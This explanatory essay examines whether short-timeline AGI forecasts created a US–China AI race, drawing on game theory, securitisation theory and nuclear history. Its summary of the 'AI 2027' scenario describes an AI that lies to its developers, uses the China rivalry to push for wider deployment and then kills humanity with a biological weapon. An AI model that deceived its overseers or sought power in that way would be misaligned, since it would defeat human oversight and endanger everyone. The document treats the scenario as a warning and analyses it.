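# The critique that short-timeline AI forecasts created a US–China race narrative

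## The essays and scenarios, and the objections to them

Several essays and scenarios published from 2024 onward forecast that AI will match human experts within a few years, and present this as part of a contest between the United States and China. Critics, including AI safety researchers, China specialists and scholars of AI ethics, argue that this writing helped bring about the contest it described, made cooperation between the two countries harder, and served the companies that build AI. The authors reply that the contest had begun before they wrote and that somebody had to describe it.

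Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. People with short timelines expect AGI within a few years. A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

The race narrative combines two claims, that the United States and China are competing to reach AGI or superintelligence first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. A person can accept either claim without the other. The two governments may compete hard over chips and exports while neither pursues superintelligence, and superintelligence may confer dominance even if only one country is trying to build it. Much of the disagreement depends on which claim a critic disputes.

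### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" in June 2024. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, described it as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations, 165 pages and about 50,000 words long. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, OpenAI had fired him that April, he says for seeking outside feedback on a safety document, and he launched an investment fund alongside the essay.

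People in the Silicon Valley AI scene had discussed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, for years before Aschenbrenner's essay, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might set up and secure a national programme. The report credits his essay with taking the idea into the mainstream. Any responsibility he bears for the race narrative is therefore mostly for amplifying it.

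His argument starts with a forecast for 2027. In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which combines the raw computing power behind a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. He estimates that each component grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. He compares the abilities of GPT-2 in 2019 to a preschooler's and those of GPT-4 in 2023 to a smart high-school student's. He concludes that four more years of the same growth should bring another jump of that size by 2027, especially once developers give the models tools and turn them from chatbots into agents that carry out tasks.

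He estimates the total growth over those four years at about 100,000-fold. The two yearly rates alone compound to only 10,000-fold, so his figure depends on the upper part of the ranges he gives. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that this growth will lead by 2027 to a model able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

He chose that threshold because automating AI research would speed up the development of AI itself. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory now. He expects progress to speed up by far less than the number of researchers grows, because experiments need computing power and the automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He treats this as the most important bottleneck and assumes a tenfold speed-up,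 which would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He calls this the "intelligence explosion", a phrase from a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Superintelligence would follow AGI perhaps within a year, or by the end of the decade if the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate.

In the China chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues by analogy with the 1991 Gulf War that superintelligence would bring military power. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, but it had a technological lead of twenty to thirty years. In a hundred-hour ground war, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. If superintelligence packs a century of military invention into less than a decade, he argues, a lead of two or three years would matter as much as the coalition's lead did. He also thinks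 such a lead would probably let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively. Even a lead of months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what an army can do with weapons a generation ahead, but much weaker evidence of how quickly a lead in research turns into weapons in the field. On that question, Aschenbrenner relies on further forecasts of robot factories that multiply rapidly, or of hacking powerful enough to shut down an older military without a fight.

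China enters the argument late, and as a country that has not yet joined the race. Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models at best comparable to those of the second tier of American laboratories, and he wrote of what to expect "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He then worked out how it could catch up:

- **Chips.** Chinese factories could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two or three times the cost for equal performance.
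- **Electricity.** He expected power to constrain the largest training clusters more than chips would, and over a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.
- **Algorithms.** The American advantage might be worth a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but the laboratories guarded it so poorly that Chinese spies could take it, or could simply take the finished model.

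He conceded that Beijing might be incompetent or stifle its own industry with regulation, but he would not count on either and wanted Washington to plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States "must win", and by a wide margin, since a two-year lead would leave room to slow down for safety. He dismisses an early treaty and would offer China a deal only once the outcome was clear. Yet in the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, where he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence by 2030, he describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". That claim is that the government will eventually get involved whether anyone likes it or not. He also wants the government to move early and America to come first. The essay therefore mixes forecasting with advocacy, and critics or defenders who treat it as only one of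 these overstate their case.

### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, published "AI 2027" in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It is a month-by-month story, with supporting forecasts in supplements. They say they wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Afterwards they added a second, more hopeful ending. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI and a prominent voice on its risks, recommended the scenario but noted that nobody has a crystal ball.

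AI 2027 bases its date on a different trend from Aschenbrenner's. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had found that the length of coding task an AI can complete doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and every four months from 2024 onward. In the extract that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, AI 2027 extends this curve and assumes that each doubling is 15 per cent easier than the last. It counts systems as "superhuman coders" once they can handle tasks that take a person somewhat more than a year. A superhuman coder can do any coding job at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer.

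In AI 2027, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and starts a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI 2027 estimates that humans alone would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With AI making research five times faster at the start of that period and twenty-five times faster by the end, the estimate falls to about four months. In the scenario, the superhuman researcher arrives in August 2027 and superintelligence in December.

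The year in the title of AI 2027 was its authors' mode, the single most likely year, not their central estimate. Their median forecasts for the superhuman coder, the dates by which each thought it was as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2030. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario to keep readers from confusing the two.

China's part begins in mid-2026, in a chapter headed "China Wakes Up". China then has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, trails the fictional American leader OpenBrain by roughly six months. The Chinese leader distrusts software firms and has tried to avoid a big AI push. He gives way when Party hawks warn that they can no longer ignore the growing race, and starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The American president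 orders cyberattacks in return, and both sides move military forces around Taiwan.

By August, in the same extract that Manuel reposted, the White House is asking whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless, and it has the Pentagon draw up a plan for strikes on Chinese data centres. OpenBrain alone holds 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and all American companies together hold 70 per cent, against China's 10. China fears losing and so wants an arms control treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats fail because Washington prefers to widen its lead. AI 2027 thus puts much of the blame for the failed diplomacy on the American side, which is an odd choice for a scenario meant to recruit readers to a national race.

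The summary of AI 2027 then describes two endings. OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them while China is only a few months behind, and the company has to choose between continuing with it and returning to a weaker model. In the "race" ending, it continues. The AI keeps citing the contest with China as a reason to deploy it more widely, and once it has enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States merges its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of officials and executives. The committee mostly uses its power well. The Chinese superintelligence has goals of its own, but the United States gets a favourable deal from it because the American system is stronger.

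AI 2027 concludes, among other things, that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety and will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. It describes its scenario as a prediction and explicitly not a recommendation. Still, even its hopeful ending has America slow down for a while and finish ahead. Neither branch shows the two governments agreeing in time to stop, which gives critics who care about cooperation a fair complaint, whatever the intent.

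Aschenbrenner and the "AI 2027" team both write that China will "wake up". Neither text describes China as already racing towards AGI at the time of writing. On that point they are closer to their critics than the heated argument suggests, but unlike the critics, they forecast that this would change within a year or two.

### Forecast, advice and warning

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. He later described it in *The Adolescence of Technology* as an attempt to picture a civilisation that had dealt with the risks of powerful AI and was using it to make life better. In the section on geopolitics, he proposed an "entente" in which allied democracies secure a lead in AI, restrict their rivals' access to chips and offer AI's benefits in return for cooperation.

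| Text | AGI date | China's role | The race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) | 2027 "strikingly plausible"; superintelligence by 2030 | Has not yet woken up to AGI, but can catch up by building faster and stealing secrets | Forecast, and recommended: the United States must win by a wide margin |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) | Possibly 2026, possibly much later | One of the autocratic rivals that a coalition of democracies should stay ahead of | Recommended, as a lead for allied democracies |
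| "AI 2027" (April 2025) | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians | Commits to the race in mid-2026, steals a model in 2027, then seeks a treaty | Forecast, and warned against |

These differences matter because people often criticise the texts together. Someone who objects to telling Americans that they must win has a case against Aschenbrenner and a milder one against Amodei. The objection does not apply to "AI 2027", which was written in the hope that the events it depicts never happen. A critic of that scenario has to argue that a vivid enough warning can have the effect of advice, which requires evidence about how readers respond.

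An objection to the dates also applies more to some forecasts than to others. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will count more against Aschenbrenner's headline claim than against the forecast by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who published medians of 2028 and later. Amodei has kept to an early date. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might arrive in as little as one to two years and might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

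The authors' commercial interests also differ. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and Aschenbrenner started a fund to invest in it. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is a non-profit. There is therefore an obvious reason to suspect Amodei and Aschenbrenner of profiting from alarm, but very little reason to suspect Kokotajlo of it.

### Three objections and a reply

Some critics argue that the essays and scenarios are self-fulfilling forecasts, which come true because people act on them. In their account, an American official reads that China will soon race for superintelligence and argues for moving faster, and a Chinese official sees the Americans speed up and argues for the same. This can happen even if nobody is lying and the forecast was wrong when its author wrote it. It also does not depend on the author's intentions, so critics can raise the objection even against Kokotajlo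 and his co-authors, who deny wanting to create such an effect.

Another objection is that the forecasts discourage cooperation. If the first country to reach superintelligence can dominate every other, neither government has much reason to trust a promise of restraint, since the other side could gain that dominance by breaking it. Short timelines make this worse, because treaties take years to negotiate. Critics fear that officials who accept both ideas will not try to negotiate, and so will never learn whether an agreement was possible.

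The remaining objection is that the race narrative serves the interests of AI companies. Companies at the centre of a national emergency can ask for public money, quick permits for power plants, defence contracts and light regulation. Some critics make nearly the opposite charge. The Decoder, reporting on Amodei's 2026 essay, noted that they accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, which would work through more regulation. Both charges can be true of different companies, so a critic who alleges that the narrative serves "the industry" ought to specify which firms gain and how.

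Any one of these charges could be true even if the others are false. The narrative might have enriched AI companies without influencing any officials in Beijing, and it might have damaged diplomacy even if the race was real.

The forecasters reply that the race had already started. Aschenbrenner could point to the American export controls on advanced chips, which were in force well before his essay and which he praised in it as prescient. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, which disputes his comparison with the atomic bomb, concedes that people in Washington had certainly been talking about a race with China. The forecasters also argue that preventing a disaster usually requires describing it first, and that if they had stayed silent, people would have faced the same decisions with less warning.

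The reply leaves open which race had started. Washington was plainly competing with China over chips by 2024, but that is different from both countries racing to build superintelligence, and the authors themselves said China had yet to wake up to superintelligence.

### What the critics accept

Many AI safety researchers share the view in these essays and scenarios that AGI may be near and could be extremely dangerous, but they reject racing towards it. A prominent example is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. He writes that people who identify with the AI safety community have increasingly split into two camps, one of which thinks superintelligence is inevitable and would therefore rather see its own side build it, as safely as it can. He adds that Amodei's entente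 strategy has been gaining ground among both safety researchers and national security officials.

People concerned with AI safety wrote the disputed texts. Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI, Amodei founded a company with safety as its stated purpose, and Kokotajlo's team wrote their scenario as a warning about AI that escapes human control. Safety researchers who criticise "AI 2027" usually want the same outcome as Kokotajlo's team, but disagree with them about how publishing such a story affects the chances of achieving it.

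Many specialists on China accept that the two countries are rivals in AI but dispute what they are competing for. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has argued from the history of earlier industrial revolutions that the lasting advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. He considers this spread, called diffusion, more important than inventing the technology first. If he is right, a government that stakes everything on reaching AGI a few months early has misjudged the source of national power. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence breaks the historical pattern, because a lead of months would be enough to disarm a rival before diffusion could matter. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and expertise on China does little to settle that question.

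Specialists also disagree about whether Chinese companies' AGI ambitions are evidence of the Party leadership's plans. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say in a footnote that they consider DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others to have strong AGI projects. Few people who follow the sector would deny that some Chinese founders want to build AGI, and DeepSeek's founder has openly said he does.

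AI ethics critics often doubt that AGI is a coherent goal, a premise the other two groups are willing to discuss. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that AGI is too ill-defined to be a sound engineering goal, since nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything. On this view, a race to AGI has no defined end, and talk of such a race draws attention away from the harm that existing systems do to workers and to people under surveillance.

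Other sceptics take a less sweeping view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe AI as a "normal technology" that will have large effects over decades. Rapid progress could weaken their argument, which concerns speed, more than Gebru's, which concerns definition.

These groups' beliefs conflict, so they shouldn't be counted together as a majority against the authors. If Gebru is right, Tegmark fears something that nobody can specify, while Ding's lesson from earlier technologies may not carry over if Tegmark is right about how close and how powerful AGI is. The charge of self-fulfilment is the one they can all make without giving up their other beliefs, because it requires only that officials on both sides come to believe in the race, even if AGI never arrives.

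## How describing a race could start one

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. In his best-known example, depositors hear a rumour that a financially sound bank is about to fail, and their withdrawals ruin it. Merton applied the same idea to war. If two governments believe war is inevitable, each will treat the other's precautions as preparations for attack and respond with precautions of its own, until both have armed for war.

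Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. If a rumour causes a run on a bank that was already insolvent, it only brings the failure forward. Similarly, a forecast is self-fulfilling only if it would have turned out wrong had nobody acted on it. Critics who accuse Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo of a self-fulfilling forecast must therefore hold that China would not have raced for superintelligence without American encouragement. If it would have raced anyway, the essays may have made the race faster or more hostile, but they didn't create it. Merton also observed that people who spread such a rumour will cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right, so a race that follows the forecasts would not by itself vindicate the forecasters.

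Researchers applied this worry to AI long before 2024. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both race talk and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. The distinction matters because the talk could do damage even if no race happens, for instance if a government drops safety rules to beat a rival that isn't racing.

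A commentary in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the perception of a race was a greater danger to each country than falling behind, because it would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Its author saw no need to fear a robot uprising, so this version of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. In June 2026, the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge announced a collection of essays on the subject by contributors including the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors warn that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself by narrowing political choices.

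### The loop, step by step

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, put the charge in its simplest form. China may not be racing at present, they write, but it may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. Spelled out in full, the loop has four steps:

1. A text persuades American officials that China is racing towards AGI or soon will be.
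2. The officials speed up American development.
3. Chinese officials notice and speed up their own.
4. Americans take this as proof that the text was right, and speed up again.

A text persuades officials only if it changes what they believe. A quotation in a speech doesn't show this, since politicians like to cite whatever supports a decision they have already made. Persuasion fails if officials already believed in the race or if they never come to believe in AGI. Rendall and his co-authors think the second outcome is likely for now, because superintelligence is still theoretical and they expect policymakers with no experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction.

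Officials who do believe in the race could respond by spending more on AI or cutting regulation. They could also restrict China's supply of chips, protect American laboratories better, or open negotiations, none of which would speed up American AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a few months' lead would be decisive would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up. Either officials have not fully accepted the race narrative, or they have accepted it but let commercial interests prevail.

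For a race to start, China has to notice the American effort and see it as a bid for superintelligence rather than as ordinary industrial policy. It also has to have enough chips to respond, and want to. It might prefer to let the Americans pay for the invention and then copy the results, or it might ask for a treaty, as the Chinese government does in "AI 2027". Chinese officials can also read American essays directly, and one by a former OpenAI employee saying that the United States "must win" could alarm them before Washington has done anything. But they would have to believe that he speaks for the American government or that the government will follow his advice.

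In the last step, people wrongly take Chinese acceleration as proof that the forecast was right all along, when the forecast could also have provoked it. The dates of Chinese plans and the reasons given for them would help distinguish the two explanations. Plans that cite an American programme, or that came soon after it, would support the critics, while plans that predate it would support the forecasters.

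Even if every step in the loop occurs, the reactions may fade. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who modelled arms races in the 1930s, found that the outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose the United States adds 10 units of spending, and each side answers any increase by the other with one half as large. China adds 5, the United States another 2.5, China another 1.25, and so on. The total American increase levels off at about 13.3 and the Chinese one at about 6.7. If each side instead answers with a larger increase than the other's, spending grows without limit. An essay that provoked a weak reaction in Beijing would have done some harm, but saying it had started a race would be an exaggeration.

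### Securing the nation or securing humanity

Gideon Futerman, a catastrophic risk researcher, made the most developed version of this charge in "Against Aschenbrenner" (2024), published within weeks of "Situational Awareness". He calls Aschenbrenner's narrative performative rather than descriptive, meaning that it helps bring about the dangerous world Aschenbrenner claims to report.

Futerman's argument rests on securitisation, a theory from political science about how an issue comes to be presented as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside normal politics. He illustrates it with a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Everyone would think it mad for the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if the country with the plant fired a missile across the border and killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.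 The number of deaths does not explain the difference, so it must come from how people understand the two threats.

The theory also concerns who or what needs protecting. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten threats to humanity, from the atomic bomb in the 1940s to climate change and biodiversity loss. In each case, Sears found two competing accounts. In one, the threat endangers all of humanity and calls for mutual restraint. In the other, a rival state endangers the nation, which responds by building military strength and seeking supremacy. When the great powers settled on the national account, they failed to deal with the common threat. They did better, at least in part, on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

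Futerman places Aschenbrenner firmly in the national camp. He counts 31 uses of "national security" in "Situational Awareness" and 6 of "humanity". "Situational Awareness" uses "existential" 7 times, but by his reading only 1 use clearly refers to AGI's threat to human survival, while 3 refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner says he worries most that China or another adversary could steal the key model just before an intelligence explosion. Futerman takes this as evidence that Aschenbrenner sees China as a greater threat than the intelligence explosion itself.

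Futerman then argues that national securitisation would defeat Aschenbrenner's own plan. Aschenbrenner wants America to gain a lead and use part of it to work on safety. But to get that lead, the government has to treat AI as a matter of national survival, which makes it unlikely to slow down once it is ahead. Futerman adds that AGI might be so expensive that it could be funded only in a national emergency. In that case, the forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 depends on people accepting the argument for one, and without that argument AGI would arrive later.

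Futerman's word counts are good evidence of how Aschenbrenner framed the issue, but not of whether anyone adopted the frame. In securitisation theory, a securitising claim works only if the speaker has authority with the audience and the audience accepts the claim. Futerman admits that Aschenbrenner was "essentially a 23 year old with an investment firm", and that The Economist published an article about "situational awareness" without naming him. He replies that expert communities have swayed such debates before, which is fair. But showing that Aschenbrenner's essay succeeded as securitisation, and was not just an attempt at it, would still take evidence from Washington and Beijing.

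He also concedes, citing Sears, that people had already securitised AI as a technology of national supremacy, and that this made Aschenbrenner's task easier. The concession weakens his case, because the more receptive Washington already was, the less any one essay could have added.

Hostility between great powers could explain Sears's findings, because powers on bad terms are more likely both to describe a threat in national terms and to fail to cooperate. The ozone hole was also an easier problem than the bomb, since manufacturers could replace the harmful chemicals and no country could have used them to conquer a neighbour. Readers of Futerman's essay also objected to a circularity. Sears includes the failure to reduce a threat in his definition of failed securitisation, so Futerman was wrong to write that such failure is "definitionally" dangerous. Futerman accepted that he had worded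 this badly and called the definition "quite slippery".

A forecast can influence events and still describe them accurately, as when a weather forecast empties a beach and proves correct, so "performative rather than descriptive" is a false choice. Futerman is right that Aschenbrenner was trying to bring about a policy, as the essay's recommendations show. He plausibly explains how the essay could do harm, but he doesn't establish that the government project would have been much less likely without it. Futerman later co-wrote "The Manhattan Trap", which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose.

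### When fear of the rival decides

Whether a change of belief can start a race depends on what each country would most like to happen. Suppose that each of two countries chooses between restraint and racing, with these payoffs to the country making the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

This is an assurance game. Both countries like mutual restraint best, but each would rather race than hold back while the other races. As an illustration, suppose restraint is worth 4 to a government if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 and 1 in those cases. If the government thinks its rival will race with probability p, restraint is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.4, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so the government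 holds back. At p = 0.6, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so it races.

Suppose a government will race if it thinks the probability that its rival will race is above some threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. A text that raises its estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 changes its policy, even though nothing about the rival has changed. If the rival sees this and reasons the same way, it will race too, and the original fear becomes correct. This is a two-party version of Merton's bank run, in which depositors' fear that a bank will fail causes it to fail. A text that raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 shifts it further but has no effect on policy. An essay's influence therefore depends heavily on how worried its readers already were.

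If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 5 − 4p and restraint 4 − 4p, where p is the probability that the rival races, so racing is better by exactly 1 whatever the government believes about its rival. Both countries race and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each by showing restraint. Nobody can start this race by exaggerating the rival's intentions, or prevent it by correcting the exaggeration, because beliefs about the rival do not affect the decision. The charge that describing a race is self-fulfilling therefore holds in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, at least if the text changes only what officials think the rival will do.

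The essays under dispute also make claims about the payoffs. A reader convinced that the loser of the race will live under permanent foreign domination will put the payoff for holding back while the rival races well below 0. If it falls to −3, the government starts racing once it thinks the probability that its rival will race exceeds 0.2, instead of 0.5. The claim of a decisive strategic advantage thus makes officials willing to race on weaker suspicions, even if they learn nothing new about Chinese plans. It may also persuade them that winning alone is better than mutual restraint, in which case they will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they are in one.

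Warnings about losing control of AI have the opposite effect, because they make racing less attractive. If racing alone is worth 2 and mutual racing 0.5, with the other payoffs at their original values, the government holds back until p reaches 0.8. "AI 2027" tells readers that China will probably race, which pushes them towards racing, and that racing may kill everyone, which pushes them away from it. A critic who says the scenario encouraged a race has to show that the first message influenced readers more than the second.

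### Which game the two countries are in

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when each game applies. They assume two identical countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which diverts resources from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. The winner gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B from using the technology later. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of misuse, war or uncontrolled AGI.

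A country that accelerates alone raises its expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and exposes both itself and its rival to the danger c. Abraham and her co-authors show that the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds c. If c is larger, they face what the RAND study calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game above.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that accelerating alone gains 20. If the danger is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. If the danger is 30, both do best if both keep to the baseline pace, but each still wants to accelerate if the other does. This is because the danger arrives in full as soon as one country accelerates, so holding back against a rival that accelerates loses ground without avoiding any of the danger. A country will therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance of its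 rival accelerating is below one in three, which requires a lot of trust even though both sides agree that the danger outweighs the prize.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the contest between the United States and China depends on shared perceptions of risk and reward, and on whether the two can verify each other's restraint. Both findings support the critics, since an essayist can influence perceptions. The model still can't demonstrate that forecasts of a race are self-fulfilling, because it gives both countries the same information and the same opinion of the danger, so neither can be wrongly alarmed. A theory of self-fulfilling forecasts would need differing perceptions and incomplete information, which the study lists among its omissions.

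In a many-round version of the RAND study's model, restraint is harder to sustain when countries expect AGI sooner. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. If the prize outweighs the danger, restraint lasts only if the baseline pace earns enough more in each round than accelerating alone would. The required margin is the net temptation to accelerate multiplied by (1 − r)/r, where r is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With a prize of 20 and a danger of 10, the net temptation is 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, restraint has to earn about 1.1 more per year. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 10 more, which is nine times as much.

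This result supports the complaint that short timelines discourage cooperation only if the prize outweighs the danger. If the danger is greater, the same formula implies that a nearer AGI strengthens the case for restraint, because the catastrophe is nearer too and accelerating would gain fewer years of commercial profit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), likewise finds that cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

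*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, compares the value of winning, W, with the harm of losing control of the AI, D. Building alone is worth less than a mutual pause if the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Amodei and Elon Musk have both given estimates at least that high, so the post argues that, on those values, the heads of some leading AI companies should regard an agreement with China as possible. A commenter replied that a powerful individual might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If such a person values winning as much as they fear losing control, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

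Fear of losing to the rival can't by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because how bad losing would be doesn't determine which game the countries are in. But that fear does lower the level of suspicion at which a country starts to race.

Aschenbrenner dismisses treaties as fanciful because the incentive to break out of them is too strong, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. But in the same passage, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, he mentions "the fear that others will act on this incentive". In a prisoner's dilemma, the incentive is enough without that fear. If he is right about the incentive, he can't have started the race by frightening people about China. But his critics have a case that describing a race could start one if countries would race in large part because they fear each other.

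### How much worse a race could get

A narrative might also make an existing race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, from none to complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. A disaster is more likely if the winner took fewer precautions. Each team also has a level of "enmity" towards the others, from zero, where it doesn't care who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

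Armstrong and his co-authors then calculated how careful each team would be once all had adjusted to one another. More enmity always made disaster more likely, and more teams usually did. In one case, enmity is at its maximum, skill can add as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. For that case, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and an 80 per cent chance with five.

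Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the model rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent if the same two teams know how skilled they both are. The leading team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is few when the lead is narrow. Halving the enmity between the teams lowers the chance to about 42 per cent.

The race narrative could increase the danger through either of these channels. Writing that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction amounts to arguing for maximum enmity, while writing that China is only months behind tells the leader that its lead is narrow. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have accurate information, but a leader that wrongly believed its rival was close would have the same reason to cut precautions as one whose rival really was, and would take the extra risk unnecessarily.

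Every team in the model is also already racing and can't decide to stay out. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that talk of a race can start one, and people who cite it for that claim are misusing it. It does support the narrower claim that hostility makes a race more dangerous.

Some strategists worry more about states knowing too little about their rivals than too much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies mainly in the long, ambiguous period before AGI, and that getting through it faster could make relations between states more stable. The disagreement is partly about which disaster to fear. Armstrong and his co-authors worry about accidents caused by cutting corners, whereas uncertainty about a rival's strength is a traditional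 cause of war. If Kreps is right, a text that hurries governments along could do some good, though this would hardly reassure anyone who thinks a deadly accident is more likely than war.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice mobilised against a nuclear rival that turned out to be well behind. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting at German interest. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on why governments accept the risks of such technologies, lists fear of a German bomb among the reasons the United States decided to build its own.

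Germany had a nuclear programme, but in 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. In late 1944, American investigators learned from German papers that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project because the reason for it had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The case supports Futerman's suspicion that a government that has organised itself for a race will find it hard to stop.

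The Manhattan Project is a poor example of how describing a race could start one. The project was secret, Germany learned little about it, and American fear of a German bomb did not lead to a larger German effort. The Soviet Union did react. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one. American secrecy thus helped provoke a country that had hardly figured in the original fear. Restraint was also hardly an option during a world war, whereas the United States and China are at peace and trade with each other. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was private, whereas "Situational Awareness" is publicly available, including to readers in Beijing.

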